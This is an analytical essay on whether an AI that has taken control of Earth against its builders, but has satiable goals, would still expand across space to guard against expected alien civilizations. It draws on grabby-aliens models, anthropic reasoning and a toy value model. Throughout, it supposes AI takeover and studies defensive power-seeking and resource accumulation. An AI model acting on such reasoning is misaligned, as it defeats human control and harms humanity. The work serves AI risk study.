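# Expected contact with alien civilizations as a pressure toward expansionist AI goals

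## The question and the argument in outline

Writers on AI risk often expect a powerful AI to spread through space because extra matter and energy would let it do more of whatever it wants. A narrower argument is that even an AI that wants very little might spread, because it expects to meet expanding alien civilizations and would rather control many stars than one when it does. Some authors go further, arguing that a long competition for territory favours agents that want territory for its own sake, so expansionist goals could become common even if few agents began with them.

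Suppose an AI has taken control of Earth against the wishes of the people who built it, and no government, army or rival machine can still threaten it. Its goals are odd but satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources would satisfy them fully or almost fully. The energy of one star would satisfy them so well that a second star would add almost nothing.

A newcomer would probably expect this AI to stay where it is, because sending ships to other stars takes effort and could go wrong, and the ships would bring back nothing the AI can use. Some astronomers used to expect the same of advanced civilizations. Michael Papagiannis, quoted in Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), argued in 1984 that only civilizations able to replace material growth with "non-material goals" would survive, and that the galaxy would fill with such stable, ethical societies.

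Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that the AI would stop expanding once it had enough. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that single wants can be satiable, since a diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface but people on dry land do not hoard oxygen canisters. However, they argue that an AI would have many wants, and one insatiable want would be enough to send it after the rest of the universe. An AI that could never be quite sure it had succeeded would also keep using resources to become surer. And if it wanted to defend anything until the end of time, it would have reason to gather matter and build defences against "distant aliens showing up millions of years from now". They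 mention aliens only in that one sentence, and they do not estimate how likely a visit is or ask whether the defences would work, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

### Ends and means

An agent's terminal goals are the things it wants for their own sake. Its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help with something else, as a person may want money to buy a house. In *The superintelligent will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended two claims about these goals that underlie almost everything written on the subject since. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final (terminal) goal, so it makes sense to imagine a very capable AI with small ambitions. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate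 ones, because the same few things are useful to nearly all of them. Territory is an obvious candidate for one of these shared intermediate goals.

An AI has expansionist goals if it values spreading or acquiring resources for its own sake. Instrumental expansion is spreading as a means to some other goal, and defensive expansion is instrumental expansion meant to protect against present or future rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a superintelligence that cares only about keeping one particular car red, and builds defences around it so that nobody can ever paint it blue. Even if those defences grew to take in a thousand galaxies, the AI would still be expanding only to keep the car red.

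A distant observer could not distinguish an AI that expands to guard against aliens from one that values expansion for its own sake, since both would send machines to the same places. Their behavior would differ if each learned for certain that the universe held no one else. The first would no longer have aliens as a reason to expand, while the second would continue and might even speed up, since it would have less need to fortify what it held.

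An agent also may not pursue something that would be useful to it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes two claims: Goal Realization, that power would make an agent's goals more likely to be realized, and Goal Pursuit, that agents will in fact seek power. Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice some of them for one. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney used decision theory to examine the question and found some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. He also found that the idea may predict little, because it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing its final goals. In his analysis, it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This result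 is hard to apply to the AI in the scenario, which already has such power on Earth but may have no chance of it in a universe that may hold other civilizations as capable as itself and much older.

### Distance, delay and probes

Nothing travels faster than light, and the nearest cluster of galaxies to our own, the Virgo cluster, is about 50 million light years away. An order from Earth would take about 50 million years to arrive there, and the reply would take as long again. An AI therefore cannot run a distant outpost by sending it orders as events unfold. It has to send copies of itself, or successors, and decide beforehand how they will act in circumstances it cannot foresee. The AI and its descendants form a lineage. Whether a lineage keeps its founder's goals is a separate question from whether the founder had good reason to send it out.

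Space is also expanding at an accelerating rate, which puts most galaxies permanently out of range. The reachable universe is the region that something leaving now at almost the speed of light could ever reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord calls this the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years and its contents at about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those astronomers can observe. Cosmologists call its boundary the event horizon, and according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the acceleration continues.

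Ord points out that a craft that travels more than about 8 billion light years, half the radius of the reachable region, can never return or send a message home. The space within that distance is only an eighth of the reachable volume, so outposts in roughly seven of every eight reachable galaxies could never report home.

The same limits apply to alien civilizations, so a fleet that leaves today from more than 16.5 billion light years away will never reach Earth. But two civilizations that both set out today at nearly the speed of light could each cover up to 16.5 billion light years, so they could meet even if their homes were almost 33 billion light years apart. An AI that expands can therefore meet rivals that could never have reached it at home, and the time of contact, when two expanding territories meet, depends partly on its own decision to expand.

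Cosmic expansion alone gives a civilization little reason to hurry. Ord calculates that the reachable volume of the universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, a loss of three galaxies. A delay of a million years would therefore lose only about 0.02 per cent of the volume, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. He concludes that a civilization could sensibly wait millions of years if waiting made its ships slightly faster or its chances of success slightly better. Rivals change this calculation, because another civilization may occupy a galaxy long before expansion puts it out of reach.

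Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, tried to work out how hard it would be to colonize other galaxies. They designed the project from technologies that known physics permits, beginning with a self-replicating probe that would land on an asteroid or planet and build copies of itself from local material. They guessed that it could weigh 30 grams, reasoning from natural replicators such as seeds and acorns. For power, they proposed dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, and on their assumptions the job would take about 31 years. Fixed launchers would then fire probes at every reachable galaxy at once, and the probes would not stop at stars along the way. On arrival, each probe would build a similar swarm and send copies of itself to nearby stars.

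Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and about 4 billion at 99 per cent. The most energy-intensive of their launches, with fusion-powered probes at 80 per cent, would use six hours of the Sun's output. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tons, their cautious upper limit, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of that output, still a short time on the cosmic scale.

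The estimate has acknowledged weaknesses. If intergalactic space contained ten times as much coarse dust as assumed, travel beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies gravitationally bound to ours, would become problematic. The efficiency of the rockets that slow the probes down matters almost as much. The two most futuristic assumptions, advanced AI and fully automated industry, are less of a worry in this scenario, since an AI able to take over a planet presumably has both. If the estimate is roughly right, an AI with one star could launch probes toward a large part of the reachable universe without noticeably reducing the energy available for its other goals.

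### Six steps

With these pieces in place the argument can be laid out in order.

1. Other expanding civilizations probably exist within reach.
2. The AI cares about what happens when they arrive.
3. More territory makes it, or the things it values, safer.
4. Nothing cheaper or less risky does as well.
5. Therefore the AI expands.
6. Lineages with expansionist goals then gain ground over the others.

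The argument combines ideas from several authors. Hanson described in 1998 how a frontier of settlement could select for certain colonists, and in 2021 he and three co-authors published a model of fast-expanding "grabby" aliens. Jim Buhler extended the idea of selection to the values of whole civilizations in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023). Yudkowsky and Soares described a satisfied AI that arms itself against aliens in the supplement to their 2025 book.

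Step 1 rests on astronomy and statistics. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they control, and estimates that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. An empty-looking sky is weaker evidence against future contact than it seems. One survey of infrared light found no obvious case of a galaxy whose inhabitants had captured most of its starlight, but it would not have detected machines that spread quietly (*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, 2026).

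Step 2 can fail even if the aliens are certain to come. An AI that wants to finish a calculation within a million years has no reason to care about what happens 200 million years from now. The step holds for an AI that wants some state of affairs to last indefinitely, and is weaker for an AI that cares less about the distant future than about the near one.

Armstrong and Sandberg combine steps 3 to 5 in a few lines. They suppose that each civilization might be content to leave the universe empty, but unwilling to risk another seizing galaxies and using them against it. Each expects the others to reason the same way, and each knows that one side's reasonable precaution is an attack to the other. They conclude that there is no justifiable reason to hold back and that, since expansion takes so few resources, "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first". This is a strong claim,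 because "always" excludes the possibility that distant outposts turn on their founder, or that expansion provokes a war that a quiet neighbour would have avoided. It also assumes that a strong defence of one star system, or an agreement with the newcomers, would protect the AI less well.

Step 5 is a conclusion about behaviour. An AI with certain beliefs and wants sends out probes, and its wants do not change. Step 6 is about which goals are common after a long time, and it does not follow from step 5. Selection requires that lineages differ in their goals, pass those goals on, and take different amounts of territory because of them. A single AI that filled the reachable universe with faithful copies of itself would satisfy step 5 without any change in goals.

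The two are in tension. If the case for defensive expansion is so strong that every sensible agent accepts it, then agents with modest goals and agents with expansionist ones will behave much alike, and selection will have little effect. Buhler raises this objection to his own thesis as the "convergent preemptive colonization argument", on which agents with other values could take the territory first, so as not to fall behind, and pursue what they care about later. He considers it almost trivial that some values help expansion more than others, but is unsure how strong the resulting selection would be.

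Step 6 could hold even if step 5 fails. Suppose AIs with satiable goals conclude that expanding is riskier than remaining small, so they stay home. The rest of the universe then goes to whoever wants it, and agents with expansionist goals end up controlling most of the territory.

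## How likely contact is, and when it would come

Nobody has observed an alien civilization, so any estimate of when one might arrive has to start from the history of life on Earth and the fact that the sky looks empty. Hanson and colleagues estimate that contact is roughly 200 million to 2 billion years away. Most later work extends or disputes this estimate, and critics have challenged nearly every step in its derivation.

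The physicist S. Jay Olson had already modelled such civilizations in a series of papers that began with *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). Olson inferred their speed from the absence of large alien domains in our sky, and how often they appear by assuming that humanity's date is typical of theirs. Olson also needed a rather complicated function for how the chance of a new civilization appearing changes over the history of the universe. Hanson and colleagues kept much of this approach but replaced the function with a simple rule from a theory of how intelligent life evolves.

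### Hard steps and human earliness

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the hard-steps theory in 1983. Life on a planet has to pass through a series of steps from dead matter to a technological civilization, such as the origin of the genetic code. Each step happens at random, with a constant chance per year. An easy step usually takes much less time than the planet stays habitable. A hard step would normally take far longer, so most planets never get past it.

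If a hard step takes *a* years on average and the planet stays habitable for only *T* years, the chance of finishing it in time is about *T/a*. For *n* hard steps that have to happen in order, the chance is about

Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The top of this fraction grows as the *n*th power of the time available, and the difficulty of the steps changes only the bottom. With six hard steps, a planet that lasts twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization, and one that lasts ten times as long is a million times as likely. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a human cell typically has to collect six or seven rare mutations before it turns cancerous.

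We can estimate the number of hard steps behind us from the timing of events on Earth. On the rare planets where life completes all the hard steps in time, the steps divide the habitable period into equal parts on average, even if some steps are much harder than others. Six steps would make seven parts, the last of which is the time remaining when the civilization appears. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. That is roughly a fifth, which implies about four steps. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues took 6 as their middle value for *n* and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. The range is wide because the evidence consists of a couple of durations from a single planet.

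With a power this large, humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest last about two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, they will produce nearly all of it, mostly in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if habitable lifetimes are capped at 10 billion years, six hard steps put humanity among the earliest 11 per cent or so.

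They explain humanity's early appearance by a deadline. If expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, and no new civilization can arise inside their territory, then every civilization that arises independently must do so early, and humanity's date is typical. On this view, our earliness is evidence that expanding civilizations exist, because it would be much more likely if they do.

### The model and its results

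In the resulting model, grabby civilizations appear at random places. The chance that one has appeared in a given galaxy-sized region by time *t* rises as (*t/k*)ⁿ, where *k* is a constant that sets how common they are. They all expand in every direction at the same speed, and each prevents others from appearing in the space it holds. The model's three parameters are *n*, *k* and the expansion speed.

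To estimate the birth rate, Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. They reason that humanity has some chance of founding one within about ten million years, and that nothing suggests our place and time are unusual for doing so. The inference doesn't require humanity to actually expand. They compare it to a person on a strange planet who senses that they could jump 1.3 metres instead of the usual half metre, and so learns about the planet's gravity without jumping. The method estimates the birth rate to within a factor of about two.

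Hanson and colleagues infer from the lack of visible aliens that grabby aliens expand at more than half the speed of light. In their model, aliens already control between a third and a half of the universe by the time a typical new civilization appears. If those aliens spread slowly, their light would travel far ahead of them, and most new civilizations would see alien domains that usually look much larger than the full moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light, so nearly every place from which an alien domain would be visible is already inside one. Civilizations still outside these domains would therefore usually see none. Olson (2018) used a simplified version of the earlier models in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* and likewise found that we might see no civilizations beyond the Milky Way even if they had filled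 a substantial part of the universe.

If expanding alien civilizations exist, the empty sky implies that they must spread fast. But the sky would look just as empty if there were no aliens, so the argument that they exist rests on how early humans appeared in the history of the universe.

Hanson and colleagues scattered many possible starting points for civilizations through a simulated universe and deleted any in territory that an earlier civilization would already have taken. They estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A rival from our own galaxy is unlikely, because quiet civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one for even one other civilization of any kind to have existed in the Milky Way.

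They also give the time to first contact under two sets of assumptions:

| Assumptions | 1 chance in 100 of contact within | 1 chance in 4 within | 3 chances in 4 within |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| *n* = 12, three quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

More hard steps bring contact closer, because they bunch civilizations' starting dates together. Expansion speed matters much less than one might expect. Hanson explained in his Overcoming Bias post *How Far To Grabby Aliens?* that slower civilizations also start out closer together, so their frontiers take as long to meet. An early version of his model, built in a spreadsheet with only one dimension of space, gave a median wait of about a billion years.

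These dates assume that both sides are expanding. If an AI stays at home, the nearest frontier has to cover the whole distance instead of half, which makes the wait a little more than twice as long in the model. An AI that would make contact in one billion years if it expanded would wait about two billion if it did not, and some frontiers would never reach it.

The model assumes that each civilization stops expanding where it meets another and keeps the territory it holds. Hanson and colleagues assume this only to calculate final territories, and they note that civilizations might fight or keep peaceful borders. Their contact dates therefore can't be used to infer how dangerous contact would be.

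### Reasoning from one's own existence

Treating humanity as a random draw is contentious, and philosophers have two main rules for this kind of reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the actual observers in some chosen group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours theories on which more observers are in your situation.

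The self-indication and self-sampling assumptions can favour opposite theories. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at the outset. On the sparse theory, the universe only ever produces two civilizations, one of which is in our position, meaning that it appears early, near a star like the Sun, and sees an empty sky. On the crowded theory there are 100 civilizations, of which ten are in our position and the other 90 appear much later around small stars. The self-indication assumption weights each theory by its number of civilizations like ours, so it favours the crowded theory by ten to one, or about 91 per cent. The self-sampling assumption weights each theory by the share of its civilizations that are like ours. That share is half on the sparse theory and a tenth on the crowded one, so the sparse theory is favoured by five to one, or about 83 per cent.

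If the crowded theory includes a deadline, so that early expanders prevent the 90 latecomers from ever appearing, all ten remaining civilizations are in our position. The self-sampling assumption then favours the crowded theory by two to one, reversing the earlier result. This is essentially the argument from human earliness. It works only if the 90 latecomers would otherwise have existed, which is why the habitability of small stars matters so much.

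Tristan Cook tested both rules in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). He gave ranges of plausible values to eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and the share of civilizations that become grabby. He then updated on when humanity arose, Earth's past and remaining habitable time, and the absence of visible aliens. He repeated the analysis with three sets of starting assumptions, from optimistic to pessimistic about how easily life arises.

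Under the self-indication assumption, Cook found it almost certain that many grabby civilizations exist or will arise in the reachable universe, and he put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe below 0.1 per cent on all three sets of assumptions. Under the self-sampling assumption, with civilizations at roughly our stage as the reference class, he was about 85 per cent confident that there are no grabby civilizations in the reachable universe, with a range from 64 to 92 per cent across his starting assumptions. Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used the same rule and reference class but reached the opposite conclusion.

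The 85 per cent figure depends heavily on assumptions about planets around long-lived stars. The self-sampling assumption favours theories on which humanity is typical, which it would be if those planets are barren or if expanders cut their histories short. Cook's starting assumptions leaned toward short habitable lifetimes, and his result favoured the first explanation. When he used much vaguer starting assumptions but required that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone fell to 59 per cent. It fell further, to 40 per cent, when he dropped the assumption that we would have noticed aliens from a distance and assumed only that we are outside their territory. He concludes that anyone certain that such planets can support advanced life should expect grabby civilizations in the reachable universe under either rule.

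Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. He accepts that few hard steps or short planet lifetimes would also explain why we are early, and says that his group's paper had conceded this. He objects that Cook built the answer into the starting assumptions by putting the median longest habitable lifetime at about 10 billion years, when the median planet lasts about 5,000 billion. Without a deadline, even a single hard step would make a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization, so finding ourselves on a young planet would force a large shift in belief toward short lifetimes. A deadline removes most of the need for that shift. The reply is fair, but the dispute still depends on whether small stars have habitable planets, since a planet can last for trillions of years without ever being fit for life.

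The result for the self-indication assumption is better supported. Cook notes that it matches earlier findings by Lukas Finnveden in 2019 and by Olson, who applied the assumption in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) after Toby Ord asked how it would change the earlier models. If the assumption is right and intergalactic travel is possible, Finnveden expects others to have colonized about 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time anything from Earth gets there. He expects others would eventually colonize about 70 per cent of the remainder even if nobody from Earth went.

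Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, found that the rule also shifts belief toward theories on which few civilizations ever expand. A theory on which one civilization in a hundred expands becomes a hundred times more probable relative to a theory on which all of them do, because many more civilizations like ours can then exist while the sky still looks empty. But if an AI that has just taken control of Earth succeeds in building launchers, it has got past whatever stops most civilizations from expanding, and by the same rule its success is a reason to think that more of them get past it too.

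Cook prefers to ask how an agent should act rather than what it should believe. If similar agents in different possible universes all make the same choice, that choice matters more in universes that contain many of them. On this approach, someone who wants to maximize total welfare should act as if grabby civilizations were nearly certain, and someone who cares about average welfare should act as if there were probably none. Both conclusions assume that an agent's stakes grow in proportion to its territory. An AI with satiable goals would not value territory that way, so it would have to work out separately how to act.

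### Criticism and newer estimates

The existence of hard steps is now in doubt. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, a 2026 paper on the steps to intelligence, describes a recent study of the five most popular candidate hard steps that offers an alternative account of Earth's history in which none of them needs to be hard. If that account is right, intelligent life may be close to inevitable on a planet like Earth once conditions allow it, and the power law that makes humanity look early no longer applies.

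The astronomer Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, dropped the hard steps from the calculation altogether. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler had argued in 1975 and 1980 that, because self-copying probes could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of its age, their absence from Earth means that nobody in the Milky Way has ever launched them. Kipping extended the argument to the whole universe. In his model each galaxy has a constant chance per year of starting a wave of probes, and the waves spread at a fixed speed. The fraction of galaxies overrun by a given time is

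f = 1 − e^−(X₁ + X₂)

where X₁ is the expected number of waves that started in a galaxy itself and X₂ is the expected number that have reached it from elsewhere. He has the waves begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, reasoning that life on Earth took about that long to produce a technological species. A more cautious start, at 7.3 billion years, allows for the age of the oldest well-studied system of small planets.

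If about one galaxy in a million had produced a wave moving at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now. With waves near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Our existence therefore means that expanders are extraordinarily rare, or that we live in one of the gaps. Similarly, in Cook's model, expanders end up with either almost none of the universe or all of it for most combinations of the number and difficulty of hard steps.

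Contact in the next two billion years seems to require the rate at which expanding civilizations arise to fall in a narrow range, high enough for one to reach us by then but low enough that none has already. Nobody knows the relevant rates to within many orders of magnitude. The self-indication assumption still favors this range, because the number of observers who see an empty sky is largest if the true rate falls there. Without that assumption, or the argument from earliness, there is no particular reason to expect the true rate to be in this range.

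Kipping had earlier criticized the grabby aliens model in a video, proposing instead that red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, have no planets suitable for creatures like us, and that aggressive expansion for some reason does not happen. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that if intelligence is nearly inevitable on planets like Earth, the observable universe, with around 10²⁴ stars, should contain an enormous number of civilizations. Each one's chance of expanding visibly would then have to be extremely small. Hanson finds this hard to believe because rough engineering calculations suggest that interstellar travel is possible. He finds it easier to believe that life almost everywhere gets stuck at an early stage. On either view, few civilizations would expand, and an AI on Earth might be the only expander in its reachable universe.

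Another possibility is that expanders are common but hard to see. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev argues that a civilization with automated industry in space would spread through small probes, archives and repair stations that give off little waste heat. He calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at one per cent of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy and could cross the galaxy in ten million years. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested in 2026 that rational AI would see no point in expansion if the main motive for it is prestige. Ivliev replies that backups and scientific observation are reasons enough, and that it is a strong assumption that every civilization would refuse to expand, since a single old one that did expand could seed a large region. He concludes that probably no such old civilization has arisen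 close enough to reach us, because even quiet probes should have left some trace nearby.

Hanson and colleagues infer from the apparent absence of alien territory in the sky that expanding civilizations are fast. They acknowledge that this inference fails if expansion is quiet and the territory looks only subtly different from the rest of the sky, and they suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular borders. Their estimate of when contact would come still holds in that case, because it hardly depends on speed. But it does assume that expanders stop new civilizations from arising in the space they hold. If quiet expanders leave young planets alone, they might already be here. They would also set no deadline for civilizations like ours to appear, so our early appearance would not be evidence that they exist.

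### What an AI could find out

An AI in control of a star system could settle several of these questions. It could study the chemistry of early life to learn how improbable each step was. It could also send instruments to planets around nearby red dwarfs. At one per cent of the speed of light, reaching the closest ones would take a few hundred to a few thousand years, far less than the expected wait for contact. Cook points out that, under the self-sampling assumption, the future is probably empty of rivals, but proof that such planets can support advanced life would mean it probably contains them.

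Telescopes would give an AI limited warning of contact. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of what astronomers might look for, reports Olson's estimate that the nearest domains of expanding civilizations would be on the order of a billion light years away. An AI would see those galaxies as they were about a billion years ago, so it could not detect a civilization that began to expand there more recently. A fast-expanding civilization would also arrive soon after the light that revealed its expansion.

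Going a long time without seeing alien civilizations would not be very informative either. In the simulated universe that best fitted the evidence, Cook found a median wait of about 1.5 billion years before any grabby civilization became visible from Earth, and a chance of about one in twenty million that one would become visible in the next century. A million years without a sighting would therefore be almost as likely in a crowded universe as in an empty one.

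The rate at which expanders appear would be harder to measure. An AI could inspect every planet in the Milky Way and find nothing whether one galaxy in a million produces an expander or one in a trillion does. It would have to calculate the rate from biology, and modest errors in estimating the difficulty of each of six steps would multiply into a very large error. It would also have to guess how often civilizations that can expand choose to, with its own history as the only example.

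No observation can show which rule for reasoning from one's own existence is correct, and on Cook's figures the choice of rule can change the chance of being alone from under 0.1 per cent to about 85 per cent. An AI might be able to settle the question by philosophical argument, or it might inherit an answer from its training without examining it. If it ended up with the self-indication assumption, it would still expect other civilizations to exist after many millions of years without detecting one.

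## Why an AI with satiable goals might still want more

Step 2 of the argument, that the AI cares about what happens when other civilizations arrive, may not hold even if the AI's goal is satiable. "Satiable" describes only how the AI values additional resources. Its goal may also be limited to a certain period or place, or require only a certain level of confidence that it has been achieved.

### Four kinds of limit

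The entry *Task goal* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Keeping one particular car red for a year is a task, but it stops being one if any of its limits is removed.

| Limit on | With the limit | Without it | Does the limit remove the reason to prepare for aliens? |
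|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Paint one car | Paint as many cars as possible | No, since aliens could still destroy the one car |
| Time | Keep it red for a year | Keep it red forever | Yes, if the time runs out before contact |
| Certainty | Be 95 per cent sure that it stays red | Be as sure as possible | Yes, if the AI is that sure even after allowing for aliens |
| Place | Care about the car in this garage | Care about cars everywhere | Only if the AI also refuses to act outside the garage |

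The case for defensive expansion depends on goals like keeping one car red forever. Such a goal takes very few resources each year, but the AI can never stop guarding the car. By contrast, an AI trying to paint as many cars as possible by next January would want everything it could reach in that time, but aliens a billion years away could not affect its goal.

Some goals, once achieved, stay achieved even if aliens arrive later. If an AI wants to have painted a car once, or to have found a proof, aliens can't change the fact that it did.

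A goal without a time limit may be harder to satisfy than it looks. The Sun will burn out in about five billion years, and an AI that wants a car to stay red after that will need fuel from somewhere else. A goal that needs only one star at a time may therefore need many stars in succession, which gives the AI a reason to gather matter even if there are no alien civilizations.

### From one want to the whole universe

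Yudkowsky and Soares's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* gives three reasons an AI might still want more. It could have one insatiable want, lasting doubt about whether it has succeeded, or something to defend until the end of time. These reasons rest on different assumptions.

The first of these treats preferences as adding together. If an AI's total satisfaction is u₁ + u₂, and u₁ has levelled off, then whatever the AI gains from another galaxy comes from u₂, however small u₂ is. This assumes that none of the AI's preferences count against expansion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is hard to satisfy. But messier goals are also more likely to include one that expansion would frustrate, such as a dislike of disturbing things or of having copies that nobody can supervise. A want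 whose satisfaction keeps growing across billions of galaxies would eventually outweigh a dislike of fixed size, but might not outweigh one that grew with every galaxy.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, discusses a related objection, that extreme amounts of power usually serve a goal no better than moderate amounts. It answers that very large amounts would still help with many open-ended goals. That is plausible, but an AI with only satiable goals has no open-ended ones. An AI that does have an open-ended goal will expand whether or not it expects to meet anyone, so the argument about aliens is unnecessary.

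In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument from adding up an AI's wants a simplification of a deeper claim about how minds plan. They think a mind that pushes as hard as it can toward an outcome is simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little, avoids pushing too hard, and avoids building anything else that would push too hard. They therefore expect that training an AI to do only a little would produce a superficial change that would not last as the AI became superintelligent. They base this on lessons from past research, and nobody has been able to test it on a superintelligence.

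*Task goal* illustrates the problem of certainty with Disney's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick scores an outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The goal looks satiable, since nothing scores above 1. But the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty, so it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. Each extra bucket makes success very slightly more probable, so the broomstick keeps pouring for as long as it can. An AI with a single red car might keep adding guards and inspections for the same reason.

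This escalation happens only if the AI maximizes its chance of success and sees no downside to extra effort. *Task goal* suggests a threshold instead, under which the broomstick carries out any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron at least 90 per cent full. No plan that passes counts as better than another. Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, so that the broomstick stops when its estimated chance of failure falls below, say, one in a billion. That would end the flooding, but it would not remove the pressure from aliens if their chance of arriving were several per cent.

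One weakness of a threshold is that it permits excess without requiring it. A broomstick told to fill a cauldron still succeeds if it floods the workshop. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *Can we just make it lazy?*, that an easily satisfied AI might find that the easiest way to do its job is to build a harder-working AI. This is possible, but a tireless new AI could also seriously endanger the car, so an AI that wanted 95 per cent confidence in the car's future would have a reason to reject many such plans.

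Expected contact with aliens gives an AI with satiable goals a reason to expand only if the AI has something to defend until the end of time and aliens would be likely to harm that thing. If the AI is defending a red car, for example, aliens might have no interest in the car, but a civilization that rebuilds every planet it reaches could destroy it anyway.

A goal can also penalize side effects. An AI that wanted a red car and as little other change to the world as possible would count launching probes at billions of galaxies as a huge side effect. But the AI in the scenario has already overthrown its builders, which is also a very large side effect, so any such penalty in its goals is probably weak or covers less than its designers intended.

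### A simple model

Suppose the value of the AI's situation is

V(r) = u(r) × S(r)

where *r* is the territory it holds, *u* is how well that territory satisfies its goals, and *S* is the chance that the achievement lasts. For *u* we can borrow a curve from the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they propose training AIs to value money and other resources according to

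u(r) = 1 − e^(−αr)

which rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1. The constant α sets how quickly it does so. If we measure *r* in stars and set α at 12, one star gives a satisfaction of 0.999994, and all the other stars in the universe together can add only 0.000006.

A small increase in territory changes the total by about

ΔV ≈ S × Δu + u × ΔS

Once the AI controls one star, Δu is almost zero and *u* is almost 1, so ΔV is about equal to ΔS. The AI gains almost nothing from the extra territory itself, so any improvement in its chance of survival is enough to favor expansion.

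Take a case with invented but moderate numbers. The AI gives contact a 15 per cent chance, which is about what Cook's analysis leaves for expanding aliens within reach under the self-sampling assumption. If contact comes, it will come in a billion years. An AI that has stayed at home survives it with probability 0.90, and one that has expanded survives with probability 0.99. The AI also discounts the future, so that the weight it gives to a year shrinks by one part in a billion annually. The share of total value that lies more than *T* years ahead is then e^(−ρT), where ρ is the discount rate. Here that share is e^(−1), or about 0.37. The gain from expanding is

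0.15 × (0.99 − 0.90) × 0.37 ≈ 0.005

or half a per cent of everything the AI cares about. That sounds small, but it is about 800 times what the AI could get by enjoying all the other stars directly. Unless expansion has costs that the model leaves out, the AI expands.

At a discount rate of one hundred-millionth a year, the time weight falls from 0.37 to about 0.00005, and the gain falls to 0.0000006. Even the trivial pleasure of owning more stars would be worth about ten times as much to the AI as the extra safety. The chance of contact matters far less than the discount rate, because the gain is proportional to the chance but shrinks exponentially as the rate rises. At the original rate, cutting the chance of contact tenfold has the same effect as delaying contact by 2.3 billion years.

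The example favors expansion in one respect, because an AI that stayed at home would wait about two billion years for contact instead of one. Accounting for this reduces the gain from 0.005 to about 0.0015.

An AI with a confidence threshold would use the same numbers differently. If it stays at home, the chance that its achievement survives is 1 − 0.15 × 0.10, or 98.5 per cent. That is enough for an AI that demands 95 per cent confidence, but one that demands 99 per cent would have reason to expand, which would raise its confidence to 99.85 per cent. A modest difference in the confidence an AI demands therefore determines whether it stays at home or colonizes the universe.

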